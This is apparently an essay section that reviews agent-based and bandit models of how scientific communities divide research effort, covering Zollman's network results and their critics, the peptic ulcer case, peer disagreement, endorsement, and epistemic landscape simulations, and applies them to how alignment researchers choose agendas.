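Zollman's model is a bandit model, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces two machines that pay out at different rates, and she can learn about each one only by playing it. She expects to earn less from the machine that looks worse, but if she never plays it, she may never find out that it is better. A doctor choosing between research on acid and on bacteria is in a similar position.

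Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, published in 2007, adapted a version by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. It works like this:

1. There is an old method with a known success rate and a new method that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Nobody knows which.
2. Each simulated scientist starts with a random credence that the new method is better.
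3. In every round she uses whichever method she currently rates higher.
4. She sees her own results and those of the people she has links to, and updates her credence by Bayes' rule. That is, she multiplies her odds by how much likelier the results are if the new method is better than if it is worse.
5. The simulation ends when everyone uses the old method, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure of the new one.

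If everyone uses the old method, the group never switches, because further work on it provides no evidence about the new one. This can happen because, under the third rule, scientists never try the method they rate lower just to learn about it. Zollman thinks this behavior is fairly realistic, since science rewards present success and everyone would prefer somebody else to do the exploring.

Zollman gives an example with four medical researchers. The new treatment is in fact better, but the two researchers who try it both get disappointing results. A result like that has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so each one multiplies a researcher's odds that the new treatment is better by two thirds.

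| Researcher | Starting credence that the new treatment is better | Treatment she tries | Credence after hearing both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | Old | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | Old | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | New | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | New | 0.46 |

All four now prefer the old treatment, so they will never try the better one again. The chance of this in the first round is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If D had not heard about C's result, her credence would have fallen only to 0.56, and she would have tried the better treatment again.

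The danger continues after the first round. When each result has a 60% chance of being favourable, the chance that disappointing results ever outnumber favourable ones by one is 2/3, and by two is 4/9. If the four researchers share everything, they all give up once their common record is two behind, so they eventually abandon the better treatment about 44% of the time. If C and D work in isolation, C gives up when her own record is one behind and D when hers is two behind. Both give up only 2/3 × 4/9, or about 30%, of the time. But then A and B never hear about the new treatment's successes. The group does best if an unlucky run of results doesn't reach the other researchers for a while, but good evidence eventually reaches everyone.

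### Fewer links, slower agreement

Zollman compared three kinds of network. In a cycle, each scientist exchanges results with two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle in which one scientist is also linked to everyone else. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. Zollman ran each network 10,000 times at each size, with the new method set as the better one in every run. The cycle reached the right answer most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The complete network was the fastest, followed by the wheel and then the cycle.

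Zollman also tested every possible network of up to six people. Among six-person networks, the share of possible links that existed predicted success better than any other common measure, and networks with fewer links succeeded more often. Success rates ranged from roughly 80% to 90%, while the average time to success ranged from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand, so a slightly more reliable network could take much longer to succeed. When only one person was still trying the new method, a complete network was almost three times as likely as the most reliable network to have nobody trying it a round later.

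Zollman's simulations used a very hard problem, as Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) later stressed in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*. The old method succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Each scientist made 1,000 attempts per round, so she could expect 501 successes with the new method, but chance typically moves the count by about 16 in either direction. In about 46% of rounds she would get fewer than 500 successes, which would count as evidence that the new method was worse.

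In 2010 Zollman published a version, motivated by the ulcer case, in which scientists are unsure about both methods. Each scientist starts as if she had already seen some successes and failures with each method, and she uses the share of successes to estimate how well it works. The more results she imagines, the more stubborn she is. Suppose two scientists both start with an estimate of 50%, one based on 4 imagined results and the other on 400. After 8 successes in 12 real attempts, the open-minded scientist raises her estimate to 62.5% and the stubborn one to only 50.5%.

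When the simulation drew the starting numbers of successes and failures from between 0 and 4, the first round of real results outweighed them, and the cycle again beat the complete network. Zollman then raised the upper limit for groups of seven scientists. At about 3,000 the three networks did equally well, and beyond that the complete network was best. Stubborn scientists don't abandon a method after one bad round, even if many people report it, and a complete network eventually gives them enough evidence to change their minds. Scientists in a cycle get much less evidence, and many of these groups had still not agreed on either method after 10,000 rounds, which Zollman counted as failure.

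A field can lose the better method by agreeing too early, or fail to adopt it because people never agree. Zollman argues that it needs "transient diversity", a variety of approaches that lasts long enough to test the alternatives and then gives way to agreement. Having few links between researchers can provide this variety, and so can researchers' stubbornness, but in his model the two together made it last too long.

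Frey and Šešelja point out in *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* that the last result depends on when the simulation stops. Given enough time, stubborn scientists in every kind of network end up with the better method. This may not help alignment researchers, who could get the right answer too late to use it.

### Changing the numbers and the rules

Zollman had written that the ranking of the three networks stayed the same for any settings. Rosenstock and colleagues checked this by varying the success rate of the better method from 50.1% to 70%, the number of attempts per round from 1 to 6,000, and the size of the group from 4 to 100. They found that the cycle had an advantage in only a small part of this range.

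With ten scientists making 1,000 attempts per round, the cycle's advantage was less than two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. This is because about a quarter of rounds give misleading results at 51%, but only about one in twenty do at 52.5%. Larger groups also reduced the advantage, even on Zollman's original hard problem. With 100 scientists, the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in all of them, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the cycle took 1,977. Smaller batches of data increased the cycle's advantage. Rosenstock and colleagues never found the complete network more reliable than the cycle in these simulations, so Zollman's claim could still be true in the sense that a tiny advantage remains, but that advantage would not justify waiting a hundred times as long.

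The effect therefore appears when the methods are nearly as good as each other, the group is small and the data are scarce. Data may be scarce in alignment, since today's experiments give only weak evidence about systems that nobody has built. But the gap between a good agenda and a bad one might be far larger than 50.1% against 50%, because an agenda could either work or be useless. The size of the group is also unclear, since its members could be individual researchers or whole teams. Rosenstock and colleagues argue that we don't know which real scientific communities correspond to which settings of the model, so we should be less confident that the effect matters in practice.

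Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, kept the problem hard but made the scientists behave more realistically. In their version, people who work on the better theory succeed more and more often as they develop it, while those who work on the worse one succeed less and less. Every community therefore gets the right answer eventually, and the question is how long it takes. Frey and Šešelja also ran versions with three further changes:

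- **Criticism.** When a rival theory does better than a scientist expected, the criticism helps her to develop her own theory, or to discover sooner that it is failing.
- **Inertia.** She switches only after the rival has looked better for ten rounds.
- **Near ties.** She treats the theories as equally good unless the rival is ahead by at least 0.1 in estimated success rate.

In groups of 4 to 11, the cycle outperformed the complete network only when scientists had no inertia and did not treat near ties as equal. Adding either habit removed or reversed the advantage. Both habits are common among real scientists, and sensible, because changing fields is hard and a theory may need time to overcome its early problems. If scientists are already slow to give up on a theory, a field gains little by keeping them uninformed about each other's results.

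Borg, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry*, replaced the slot machines with theories made up of arguments. Their scientists explore these theories, find objections from rival theories, and look for replies. Reading other people's work takes time away from their own. In groups of 10 to 100, sharing more information made scientists faster or more successful, or at least did no harm, and groups that shared nothing did worst. The comparison with Zollman isn't exact, because Borg and colleagues count a run as successful if no rival theory has more scientists working on it than the best one, even if the field is still divided. Still, their more detailed model of scientific debate doesn't support the advice to communicate less.

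### Was Palmer to blame?

Zollman's model seemed to have one advantage over its rivals, a real example from medicine. Radomski and colleagues tested that example by asking how many people were still working on the bacterial hypothesis just before Palmer's study appeared.

They searched PubMed, a database of medical literature, for English-language articles from 1943 to 1953 about the causes of peptic ulcers. The search returned 184 distinct papers. They obtained 163 of these and discarded one that was mislabeled. They then searched the full texts for words containing "bacter" or "spiroch" (spirochetes are a type of spiral bacteria) and read every passage that contained one. Only four of the 162 papers mentioned bacteria as a possible cause of ulcers, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. The string "acid" appeared in 145 of the 162.

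A broader search gave a similar result. PubMed has 10 records from 1943 to 1953 that contain both "peptic ulcer" and a word beginning with "bacter", and most of them were about something else, such as infections after an ulcer had burst. It has 13 from 1954 to 1964. If Palmer had destroyed an active line of research, we would expect the number to have fallen.

Radomski and colleagues offer several other reasons why doctors lost interest. Early in the century, researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria. Edward Rosenow, the best known of them, thought streptococci from infected teeth and tonsils caused ulcers and recommended surgically removing the infected tissue. Other researchers could not replicate his experiments, and by 1940 the theory was discredited. Meanwhile, the surgeon Lester Dragstedt showed that acid alone could produce ulcers, and from 1943 he successfully treated patients by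 cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. Ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War, which encouraged doctors to blame stress. Many doctors thought several causes acted together, so they weren't choosing between two hypotheses the way Zollman's gamblers choose between two machines.

The study covers only English-language articles in one database, so it could have missed a more active bacterial tradition in other languages. Software rather than people assigned the subject labels for 80 of the 186 search results. Since the study starts in 1943, it can't show when the decline began, and citation records from the period are too patchy to show how many people relied on Palmer. But the sample includes papers from the leading American and British journals, so it is hard to believe that many English-speaking specialists were pursuing the bacterial hypothesis in 1953 and dropped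 it because of Palmer.

The revision also undermines an earlier attempt to fit a model to the case. Frey and Šešelja had assumed the standard timeline, in which research began by 1900 and everyone worked on acid from the 1950s to the 1980s. They kept only the simulated histories in which agreement on the worse theory lasted less than a third of the run. About 7% of the histories from cycles met this condition, compared with 0.6% of those from complete networks. They concluded that wide communication was unlikely to be the cause and that the doctors had more probably lacked criticism or caution. If nearly everyone had abandoned the bacterial hypothesis by 1943, the period of agreement was longer than they assumed, and they may have kept the wrong histories.

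Radomski and colleagues doubt that anyone will easily find a replacement example. In a suitable case, a community would have pursued the better hypothesis and then dropped it mainly because misleading results spread widely. Scientists usually respond to a surprising negative result by arguing about it, so some keep working on the hypothesis. Wide circulation also makes it more likely that somebody will notice a mistake. In 1940, two Boston researchers, Freedberg and Barron, warned that the kind of stain Palmer later used was unsuitable, and Palmer cited their paper.

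The ulcer case is still a good example of neglect, whatever caused it. Before the PubMed study, Šešelja and a co-author had argued that the bacterial hypothesis deserved work on the evidence available in the 1950s, because researchers had reasonable replies to each main objection. For instance, they could have answered Palmer by repeating his study with a silver stain. The hypothesis didn't have to seem probable to doctors in 1955 to deserve work. In Kitcher's terms, it had a modest chance of success and almost nobody working on it, so one more researcher could have added a lot. The failures that had discredited it concerned the wrong bacteria, mostly in the wrong part of the body. An alignment researcher who rejects an agenda because its early versions failed should check that she isn't making the same mistake.

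### Variety without secrecy

Rosenstock and colleagues greatly narrowed Zollman's result about networks, but they accept the more general claim about transient diversity and report that it holds in all the models they discuss. Zollman (2025) now takes a similar view in *Beliefs and Social Networks*. He argues that variety helps with hard problems but matters little with easy ones, which people tend to solve anyway, and that there is no general answer to whether more communication is good or bad.

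Experiments with people give the original idea some support. In several of them, researchers put volunteers in networks to search for good solutions to a problem, and restricting what the volunteers saw sometimes improved the group's performance by making them try more different things. But Zollman also warns that preserving variety slows agreement, and that some ways of doing it tend to split a community into hostile camps. The later work gives an alignment team no good reason to keep its results to itself, though a team that read only the 2007 paper might decide to.

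Rosenstock and colleagues observe that it would be odd to respond to a shortage of data by ignoring some of it. Scientists have better ways to avoid early agreement. They could require more data before they accept or reject a theory, or keep investigating both options even when one looks worse. In simulations by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, scientists tried the option they rated lower in a fixed share of rounds. The cycle did better than the complete network when they rarely did this, but worse when they did it often, because the complete network could then use everyone's results while still testing the alternative. Rosenstock and colleagues found that both differences shrank when the problem got easier.

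In Zollman's models, nobody works on an agenda she thinks will probably fail. Zollman presents this as an improvement on Kitcher, who needed prizes to get scientists to work on theories they thought were wrong. Zollman's scientists pursue different theories because they sincerely disagree, either because they have seen different results or because they are stubborn. Borg and colleagues object that this treats believing a theory and deciding to pursue it as the same thing. The newcomer who gives her agenda a 10% chance would drop it at once under Zollman's rules. A modeller has to give simulated scientists separate rules for what to believe and what to work on to find out whether a field can share all its evidence, agree on the odds and still keep people on the unlikely agenda.

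## Simulated scientists whose beliefs and choice of work follow separate rules

Justin, Šešelja and colleagues (2025), in *The Mix Matters*, built a bandit model with separate rules for belief and choice of work. They wanted to know what scientists should do when they disagree with an epistemic peer, someone equally competent who has seen the same evidence. Conciliationists think each should move towards the other's view, while defenders of steadfastness think a scientist may keep her own. Some critics add that conciliation is bad for science, because a field whose members all come to agree will stop testing alternatives. Justin and colleagues suspected that these critics were conflating what scientists believe with what they investigate. A scientist who loses confidence in a theory because a colleague rejects it can still keep testing it.

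### Nine kinds of community

The simulated scientists work in a complete network on Zollman's hard problem, where the two success rates are 50.1% and 50%. Each scientist runs 1,000 tests per round. The simulation adds a new step after they update on the results, in which they tell one another their estimates of the two success rates and may revise them again. Since everyone sees all the data, any remaining disagreement comes from their starting opinions, which the simulation sets at random.

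The belief rules govern the final revision:

- A steadfast scientist ignores her colleagues' estimates, although she still uses their data.
- An averaging scientist replaces her estimate of each method with the group's average.
- A scientist who lowers her resilience keeps her estimate but acts as if fewer results supported it, so that new evidence moves her more.

The last rule suits a scientist whose colleagues disagree with her in different directions. She has reason to think she made a mistake, but no reason to raise her estimate rather than lower it. Suppose her estimate is 50%, based on 2,000 results, and one colleague's is 60%. Under the model's settings, she discounts 1,000 of her results because of that gap. If the next 1,000 tests include 540 successes, her estimate rises to 52% instead of 51.3%.

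Three further rules govern what she tests. Under the first, she always tests her favourite method, as Zollman's scientists do. Under the second, she tests her favourite but tries the other method in 0.5% of her choices. Under the third, she switches only after the other method has looked better for ten rounds. Justin and colleagues ran every combination of belief rule and pursuit rule for groups of 3 to 12 scientists, with 1,000 runs of 10,000 rounds per setting. A run counted as a success if everyone was choosing the better method at the end.

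### When agreement does harm

Averaging hurt groups whose members always tested their favourite method. From the second round on, it gives these scientists identical estimates whenever they choose, so they all test the same method, and unlucky results can make the whole group abandon the better one at once. Such results are common. If ten scientists all test the better method and pool their 10,000 results, they see fewer than 5,000 successes about 42% of the time. Lowering resilience did similar damage, because scientists whose estimates move easily soon reach much the same estimates from the same data. Steadfast scientists kept different opinions for longer, which gave them the transient diversity that Zollman had recommended.

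When scientists tried the method they rated lower in 0.5% of their choices, the averaging groups did as well as the steadfast ones. Together, ten such scientists test that method about once every 20 rounds, or 500 times in a run, so they have many chances to discover a mistake. Justin and colleagues kept the rate this low because frequent exploration would have made the problem easy for everybody. For most group sizes, some runs still failed.

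Delay also helped, but less completely. With a ten-round delay, all groups did better than when they always followed their favourite, and steadfast groups still did best. With a 50-round delay, averaging groups of ten ended up with the better method in 93.1% of runs and steadfast groups in 95.7%. If the two belief rules were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in a hundred comparisons, so averaging was probably still slightly worse. Longer delays narrowed the gap further.

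In principle, these results answer the question that Zollman's models left open. A group can share all its evidence, agree completely on the odds and still find the better method, as long as that agreement doesn't determine what everyone works on. But Justin and colleagues tested only one pair of success rates, which created the same very hard problem that Rosenstock and colleagues had criticised. Their results don't show whether averaging would do as much harm if one method were clearly better.

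The runs were also very long. If a round stands for a month of work, 10,000 rounds take more than 800 years. A group of ten exploring at the 0.5% rate would wait 20 months on average before anyone tried the neglected method, and a group of three would wait about five and a half years. Alignment researchers who expect dangerous systems soon would need to put some people on the less likely agendas from the start rather than rely on occasional exploration.

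### Douven's earlier model

The philosopher Igor Douven had published a simulation of peer disagreement in 2010, and critics of conciliation have drawn support from it. In it, scientists try to estimate an unknown quantity between 0 and 1. In every round each of them receives a noisy measurement and forms a new opinion:

new opinion = w × (average of her own and like-minded colleagues' opinions) + (1 − w) × (new measurement)

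Steadfast scientists count only their own previous opinion and set w at 0.5. Conciliatory scientists also count any colleague whose opinion is within 0.1 of theirs, and set w at 0.9. The steadfast group quickly got roughly the right answer but never got much closer, while the conciliatory group took longer and ended up more accurate. Douven and Christoph Kelp later argued that the right response to disagreement may depend on an investigation's purpose.

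Justin and colleagues object that the conciliators not only listen to others more but also give new measurements much less weight than the steadfast scientists do. When Justin and colleagues set this weight, w, at 0.5 for everyone, the conciliators were at least as accurate as the steadfast scientists, and speed depended mainly on w. The trade-off between speed and accuracy therefore seems to come from how much weight each group gives new measurements.

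They also doubt that Douven's scientists handle evidence rationally. A steadfast scientist who starts at 0.5 and receives the measurements 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 ends up at 0.7, whereas the average of the four measurements is 0.6. This happens because the last measurement counts for half of her opinion, no matter how many came before it.

The scientists in Douven's model never choose what to study, which matters more here than either flaw. They all get the same kind of measurement regardless of their opinions, so the group cannot lose evidence by agreeing. A simulation like this can't show whether agreement narrows a field's research.

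### Groups that succeed where each member would fail

Averaging can be a reasonable policy for each scientist and still hurt her group. Justin and colleagues see this as an example of the Independence Thesis. In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks divide the thesis into the claims that rational individuals can form irrational groups and that rational groups can consist of irrational individuals. They proved a version of each claim for bandit problems, using a demanding standard of success that requires a scientist's chance of choosing the best option to approach 1 as her work continues.

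The running example is a psychologist choosing among theories of how people represent concepts. Suppose that in round n she tests a random theory with probability 1/n, and otherwise tests whichever theory has done best so far. This succeeds if she works alone, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so she never stops testing the alternatives, although she tests them less and less often.

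Now suppose she tests at random less often when she can see other people's results. If she sees three times as many results as she produces herself, her rate of random testing becomes 1/n³. The sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … stays below 1.21, so she can expect to make little more than one random test, however long she works. Three psychologists who follow this policy together may permanently settle on an inferior theory, even though each would have found the best one alone.

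In the model for the second claim, each psychologist has a favourite theory. She tests it with probability 1/n and otherwise tests whichever theory has done best so far. Working alone, she can easily get stuck, because she never tests any others. But a connected group succeeds if every theory is somebody's favourite. The proponent of the best theory keeps returning to it until her neighbours learn how good it is. They then take it up, and their neighbours learn from them.

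This proof fits the newcomer with the 10% agenda better than the simulations do. All three pursuit rules that Justin and colleagues tested start from the scientist's favourite, so none represents a person who chooses a method because few others are using it. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues deliberately make assumptions only about what scientists do, not what they believe. A psychologist can therefore agree with everyone else that her theory is unlikely to be right and still be the one who keeps testing it.

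However, the guarantee holds only in the long run, over an unspecified period. It also requires a proponent for every theory, and nobody in alignment has a complete list of possible agendas. Individual and group success are not entirely independent, since Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also proved that a group succeeds if every scientist in it uses a method that would succeed whatever her colleagues did.

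Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, are sceptical of claims that a real group succeeded because its members were irrational. They suggest that some of these cases are better understood as cooperation. A psychologist who keeps testing her favourite theory would be foolish to do so if she were working alone, but she is not being irrational if she does it because she knows others are covering the rest.

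### Working on what one doesn't believe

A simulated scientist tests every method equally well, whatever she thinks of it. A person who gives her agenda a 10% chance might work half-heartedly, or give up after the first bad result. Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* describes an attitude that could keep her going. Its example is Ellie, an imaginary entomologist who studies the brilliantly coloured wings of the Madagascan sunset moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic, and she agrees that this is more likely. But few people are working on a newer idea, that the moths use the colours to signal to each other, so she pursues it. She defends it in papers and discussions for years, though outside work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

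Fleisher calls Ellie's attitude "endorsement". A researcher who endorses a claim is inclined to assert it, feels obliged to defend it, reasons from it, plans her research around it and sticks with it through setbacks. She must think it could be true and be trying to help her field's inquiry, but she can endorse it while thinking it is probably false.

Endorsement applies only inside a field of research. Fleisher, in *A Defense of Endorsement*, holds that a researcher who is betting, doing engineering or advising on public policy should follow her credences. This restriction is essential in alignment, where research and engineering often happen in the same company. A researcher may spend years working on the assumption that a certain method makes AI systems honest. If a developer asks her whether it is safe to release a system that depends on the method, she should say how likely she really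 thinks it is to be safe.

Fleisher also uses decision theory to work out which theory a researcher should endorse. The value she gets from endorsing a theory depends on whether it is true, how informative it is, and her marginal contribution. For Fleisher, the field's need for work on a theory is a good epistemic reason to pursue it, even if the researcher considers it inferior. Kitcher regarded such a choice as rare altruism. Fleisher adds a bonus for the theory the researcher already endorses, so that she doesn't drop it at the first strong objection. Without some limit, that bonus could keep her on a dead agenda indefinitely, so she would do well to decide in advance which results would make her leave.

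The alternative is to leave unlikely agendas to people who sincerely believe in them. Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt argued that disagreement among scientists is valuable, using the dispute over small skeletons found on the Indonesian island of Flores as an example. Some scientists thought the skeletons belonged to a new human species, *Homo floresiensis*, and others thought they belonged to modern humans with a growth disorder. As Fleisher recounts, the dispute led researchers to look for new evidence, re-examine old assumptions and answer objections they might have overlooked. In psychological experiments, groups whose members start out disagreeing and argue also tend to reason better.

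Justin and colleagues reply that looking for evidence is a kind of inquiry, and that a scientist can persist in it without persisting in her belief. They are right, but the Flores case can't show that doubters would have argued as hard. Fleisher's own example of courageous research on an improbable theory is Marshall and Warren's work on ulcers, but Marshall probably believed the theory, since he drank bacteria to make his point.

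But Berzelius did careful work on atomic weights while reluctant to accept the atomic theory. Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, use the physicist William H. Bragg's early twentieth-century work to defend the claim in their title. So people can do good science without believing their conclusions, but we can't infer from a few famous cases how well doubters usually work. Fleisher lets a researcher count her enthusiasm as a reason to pursue a theory, because she will contribute more to work she likes. Her enthusiasm isn't a reason to believe the theory. If the newcomer knows that she would work at half speed on an agenda she doubts, she should halve her estimate of what she would add to it.

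### What to tell funders

Anyone who defends a claim for years may start to believe it without any new evidence. Fleisher thinks that requiring authors to believe what they publish, as a safeguard, would backfire because it would give them a professional incentive to talk themselves into their theories.

Fleisher discusses a story by the philosopher Roderick Firth in which a funder creates the same incentive. An atheist scientist wants a grant from a religious organisation that funds only believers, and he is too bad a liar to fake belief. The grant would lead to many discoveries. Fleisher thinks it would be irrational for him to believe in God for the sake of those discoveries, though he could rationally endorse the claim that God exists. But endorsing the claim wouldn't honestly qualify him for the grant, since the organisation requires belief. Similarly, if an alignment funder supports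 only true believers, doubters must deceive themselves, deceive the funder or go without the money. A funder would do better to ask what the project would add if it worked, and what people would learn if it didn't.

Applicants have obligations too. Fleisher distinguishes assertions that report evidence, which listeners are supposed to believe, from assertions that advocate a theory, which listeners are supposed to challenge. Someone who declares at a philosophy conference that her theory is correct deceives nobody, because everyone expects an argument. Fleisher concedes that this defense fails when the audience doesn't know the convention. "This agenda will let us control advanced AI" may be a fair way to start a debate at a workshop, but it looks like a forecast in a grant application.

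Exaggeration may do only modest damage to the division of labour. In the example from Kitcher's model, with 100 researchers and ceilings of 0.6 and 0.1, if advocates persuade funders that the weaker agenda's ceiling is 0.4, the funders support a split of 54 to 46 instead of the best split of 68 to 32. This lowers the field's chance of success by about one percentage point. The greater danger is that a developer later believes the same advocates and relies on their method.

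### Agreeing on the odds and dividing the work

The newcomer who takes the 10% agenda should therefore tell people that she gives it a 10% chance of success, and explain why she is working on it anyway. If colleagues who know as much as she does put the figure at 30%, she should usually move her estimate towards theirs. She has less reason to move if she has evidence they lack, or grounds for doubting their judgement. People who already work on an agenda tend to know the most about it, but many of them joined because they were hopeful, so she shouldn't treat their average estimate as unbiased. She can then decide separately where her work would add most.

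She should also keep a record of her first estimate. The philosopher Zach Barnett worries that a field loses useful information when its members report only views they have already adjusted to fit everyone else's. Fleisher replies that a researcher can report her personal inclination separately when somebody is pooling judgements. If nine colleagues say 30% and she says 10%, the average is 28%. A survey that recorded her answer as 28% would count her colleagues' opinions twice.

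Fleisher, in *How to Endorse Conciliationism*, applies the same separation to conciliationism itself. Many philosophers reject the view, so a conciliationist should apparently become less confident in it. Fleisher answers that the conciliationist can lower her confidence and keep defending the view as a research position.

How researchers treat other people's long shots also matters. Šešelja (2026), in *Scientific Disagreements*, argues that when there are signs that a disagreement is reasonable, scientists should treat the rival position as serious competition and keep exchanging criticism with its supporters. On this view, they shouldn't dismiss a rival's work as futile in conference decisions, teaching or funding without good grounds. In 1983, a conference of the Gastroenterology Society of Australia accepted 56 of the 67 abstracts it received but rejected the one Warren and Marshall had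 submitted on their results. The organisers could have thought the bacterial hypothesis improbable and still given it a place on the programme.

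## Mavericks and followers: models of search among many approaches

In most of the models so far, scientists choose between two fixed options. A researcher who joins an alignment agenda has many more choices. She has to pick a question, an AI model to study, a tool and a way of judging the results. Changing one of these gives her a slightly different approach, which may work about as well as the last one. When an approach fails, she therefore learns more about similar approaches than about distant ones. A model with two options can't represent this similarity.

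It also leaves out invention. Rogier De Langhe points out in *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) that new theories come from the same labour that develops old ones, so a field that puts everyone to work on existing theories will never have any others. In De Langhe's model, the expected payoff from contributing to a theory is

(A + 1)<sup>α</sup> / (P + 1)

where A is the number of people working on the theory, P is the number of contributions it has already received, and α measures how much people gain from working on the same thing. A brand-new theory has no workers and no contributions, so its payoff is always 1. Suppose nine people work on an existing theory and α is 2. The payoff starts at 100, falls to 1 after 99 contributions, and is only 0.1 after 999. Scientists choose theories in proportion to these payoffs, so they become more likely to start a new theory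 as the old one is used up, and the field moves in cycles.

### A map with two hills

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon 2009) represents the similarity between approaches as distance on a map. The map, called an epistemic landscape, covers one research topic, such as how young children understand pretend play. Each point is an approach, which is a combination of questions, instruments, methods of analysis and background theories. Two studies that differ only in the age of the children would be close together. The height of a point is its significance, or how much scientists would value the truths that the approach yields.

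The map is a grid of 101 by 101 patches, which makes 10,201 approaches, and it wraps around so that it has no edges. Two smooth hills rise from flat ground where approaches yield nothing of interest, and the flat ground takes up roughly four fifths of the map. Scientists start at random places on it. They can't see the hills from a distance, but as soon as they visit a patch they learn its exact height, at no cost. In each cycle of the simulation they move according to one of three rules:

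- **Controls** ignore everybody else. A control keeps going while she is climbing, and steps back and picks a new direction if she finds herself going downhill. On flat ground she occasionally changes direction at random.
- **Followers** look at the eight patches around them. If somebody has already visited one that is higher than a follower's own, she moves there. Otherwise she tries an unvisited patch, and stops if there are none.
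- **Mavericks** avoid explored ground. Unless her last step took her downhill, a maverick moves to a random neighbouring patch that nobody has visited.

The mavericks seemed to do far better than the other groups. Ten of them found both peaks in 99% of runs, taking 80 cycles on average. Ten controls did so in 95% of runs, but took 6,075 cycles on average when they succeeded. Ten followers never found both, and even 200 followers did so only 12% of the time. Weisberg and Muldoon also measured what share of the patches on the hills each group visited. 400 mavericks visited 90% of them within 200 cycles, while 400 followers visited only 17% after 1,000.

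Weisberg and Muldoon then mixed the two types. Adding ten mavericks to 100 followers raised the share of significant approaches found from 7% to 15%, and adding ten to 400 followers raised it from 17% to 28%. Because the gain was bigger in the larger group, they inferred that the mavericks were also leading followers to better approaches. But ten mavericks working alone found 12% in the same number of cycles, more than the 8 and 11 percentage points gained by adding them to the two groups.

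Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that the best community has many followers and a few mavericks. But communities made up entirely of mavericks did best in their own simulations, so their argument for a mixture also assumed that mavericks need more resources, since they can't borrow their neighbours' techniques and equipment. In *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg (2010) tested this argument by making each maverick's move use ten times the resources of a follower's. To his surprise, groups of mavericks still did better than mixed groups in most scenarios. Mixed groups did better only when resources were so scarce that the mavericks had to stop almost at once.

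### Two faults in the code

The followers' results were suspiciously bad. *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson 2015) reports errors in two of the three rules in the original program.

Under the published rule, a follower moves to a visited patch only if it is higher than her own, but in the program she also moved if the two were equally high. A follower alone on flat ground would therefore step onto a new patch, find that the only visited patch nearby was the equally high one she had just left, and go back. She would then move between the two for the rest of the run. Most followers spent the simulation going back and forth between two worthless patches in this way, and only those who started beside a hill ever climbed one.

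The controls appeared so slow because they stood still in 98% of cycles on flat ground. On Alexander and colleagues' reading of the published rule, they should have kept walking. Alexander and colleagues corrected both rules and ran the simulations again. They also added a rule of their own, based on how animals move in groups. A scientist in this "repulsing swarm" turns away if a colleague ahead of her gets too close, and otherwise keeps going. When she is on a hill, she has a small chance in each cycle of guessing the way to the top.

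| Rule followed by all 100 scientists | Average cycles to find both peaks | Share of significant approaches found after 200 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | 52 | 23% |
| Mavericks | 54 | 37% |
| Controls | 42 | 67% |
| Repulsing swarm | 41 | 86% |

The controls, who ignore everyone else, now beat the mavericks on both measures. They also beat the 55% that Weisberg and Muldoon originally reported for 100 mavericks. The swarm's 86% is partly due to its members moving on after they reach a peak, while the others stay there, but the comparison of times is fair.

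The benefit of mixing mavericks with followers also disappeared. Without mavericks, a group of 100 correctly programmed followers found 23% of the significant approaches. When 50 mavericks joined them, the followers themselves found 21%. The whole group found more, but only because its total included the mavericks' discoveries.

Alexander and colleagues distinguish two meanings of the division of cognitive labour, which are variety of topic, where scientists work on different approaches, and variety of strategy, where they choose approaches in different ways. Kitcher's chemists all weigh the same odds and the same head counts, yet they can end up on different methods. The members of the swarm also spread out by following a single rule. So a field that wants people on unpopular agendas doesn't necessarily need researchers who are rebels by temperament. It may be enough for everybody to take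 into account where the others are.

### How far scientists can see

In *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, Thoma argued that a variety of strategies could still be valuable, but that Weisberg and Muldoon had modelled it badly. The followers in their model spend much of their time repeating other people's work, which adds nothing in a simulation that counts only the first visit to a patch. By contrast, the economists who followed John Maynard Keynes in the 1930s worked out formal models and policies that his *General Theory* had left undone. Thoma also objected that scientists in the model can see and move only one patch at a time. If a cycle represents two months, a researcher would know nothing about work she could be doing herself in four months.

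Thoma kept the map with two hills but gave the scientists new rules. Explorers go to the unvisited patch farthest from anyone else's work, while extractors go to the unvisited patch closest to the best discovery somebody else has made. Neither type deliberately repeats others' work. Thoma then varied how far both types could see and move.

When agents could see only one patch ahead, groups of explorers did best for most of the run. After 50 rounds, 40 explorers had found 15% of the total significance, compared with 8% for an even mixture of explorers and extractors. The mixture edged ahead only after about 300 rounds, when 90% had already been found. When agents could see three or more patches ahead, mixed groups did best, followed by extractors and then explorers. The advantage of mixing grew with the range up to ten patches, the largest limited range that Thoma tried. Mixed groups' results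 also varied less. After 150 rounds at a range of ten, the standard deviation was 12.5 percentage points for groups of extractors and 3.1 for groups with 40% explorers.

This is probably because extractors can exploit a discovery only if they hear about it, and at short range a successful explorer has to pass right beside them. But when scientists could see everything and move anywhere on the map, extractors rushed to the higher hill as soon as someone found it and neglected the lower one, so overall progress was slower than at a range of ten.

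These results assume that good approaches lie next to other good ones, which is why extracting works. Thoma got the same results with three or four hills, but those hills were smooth too.

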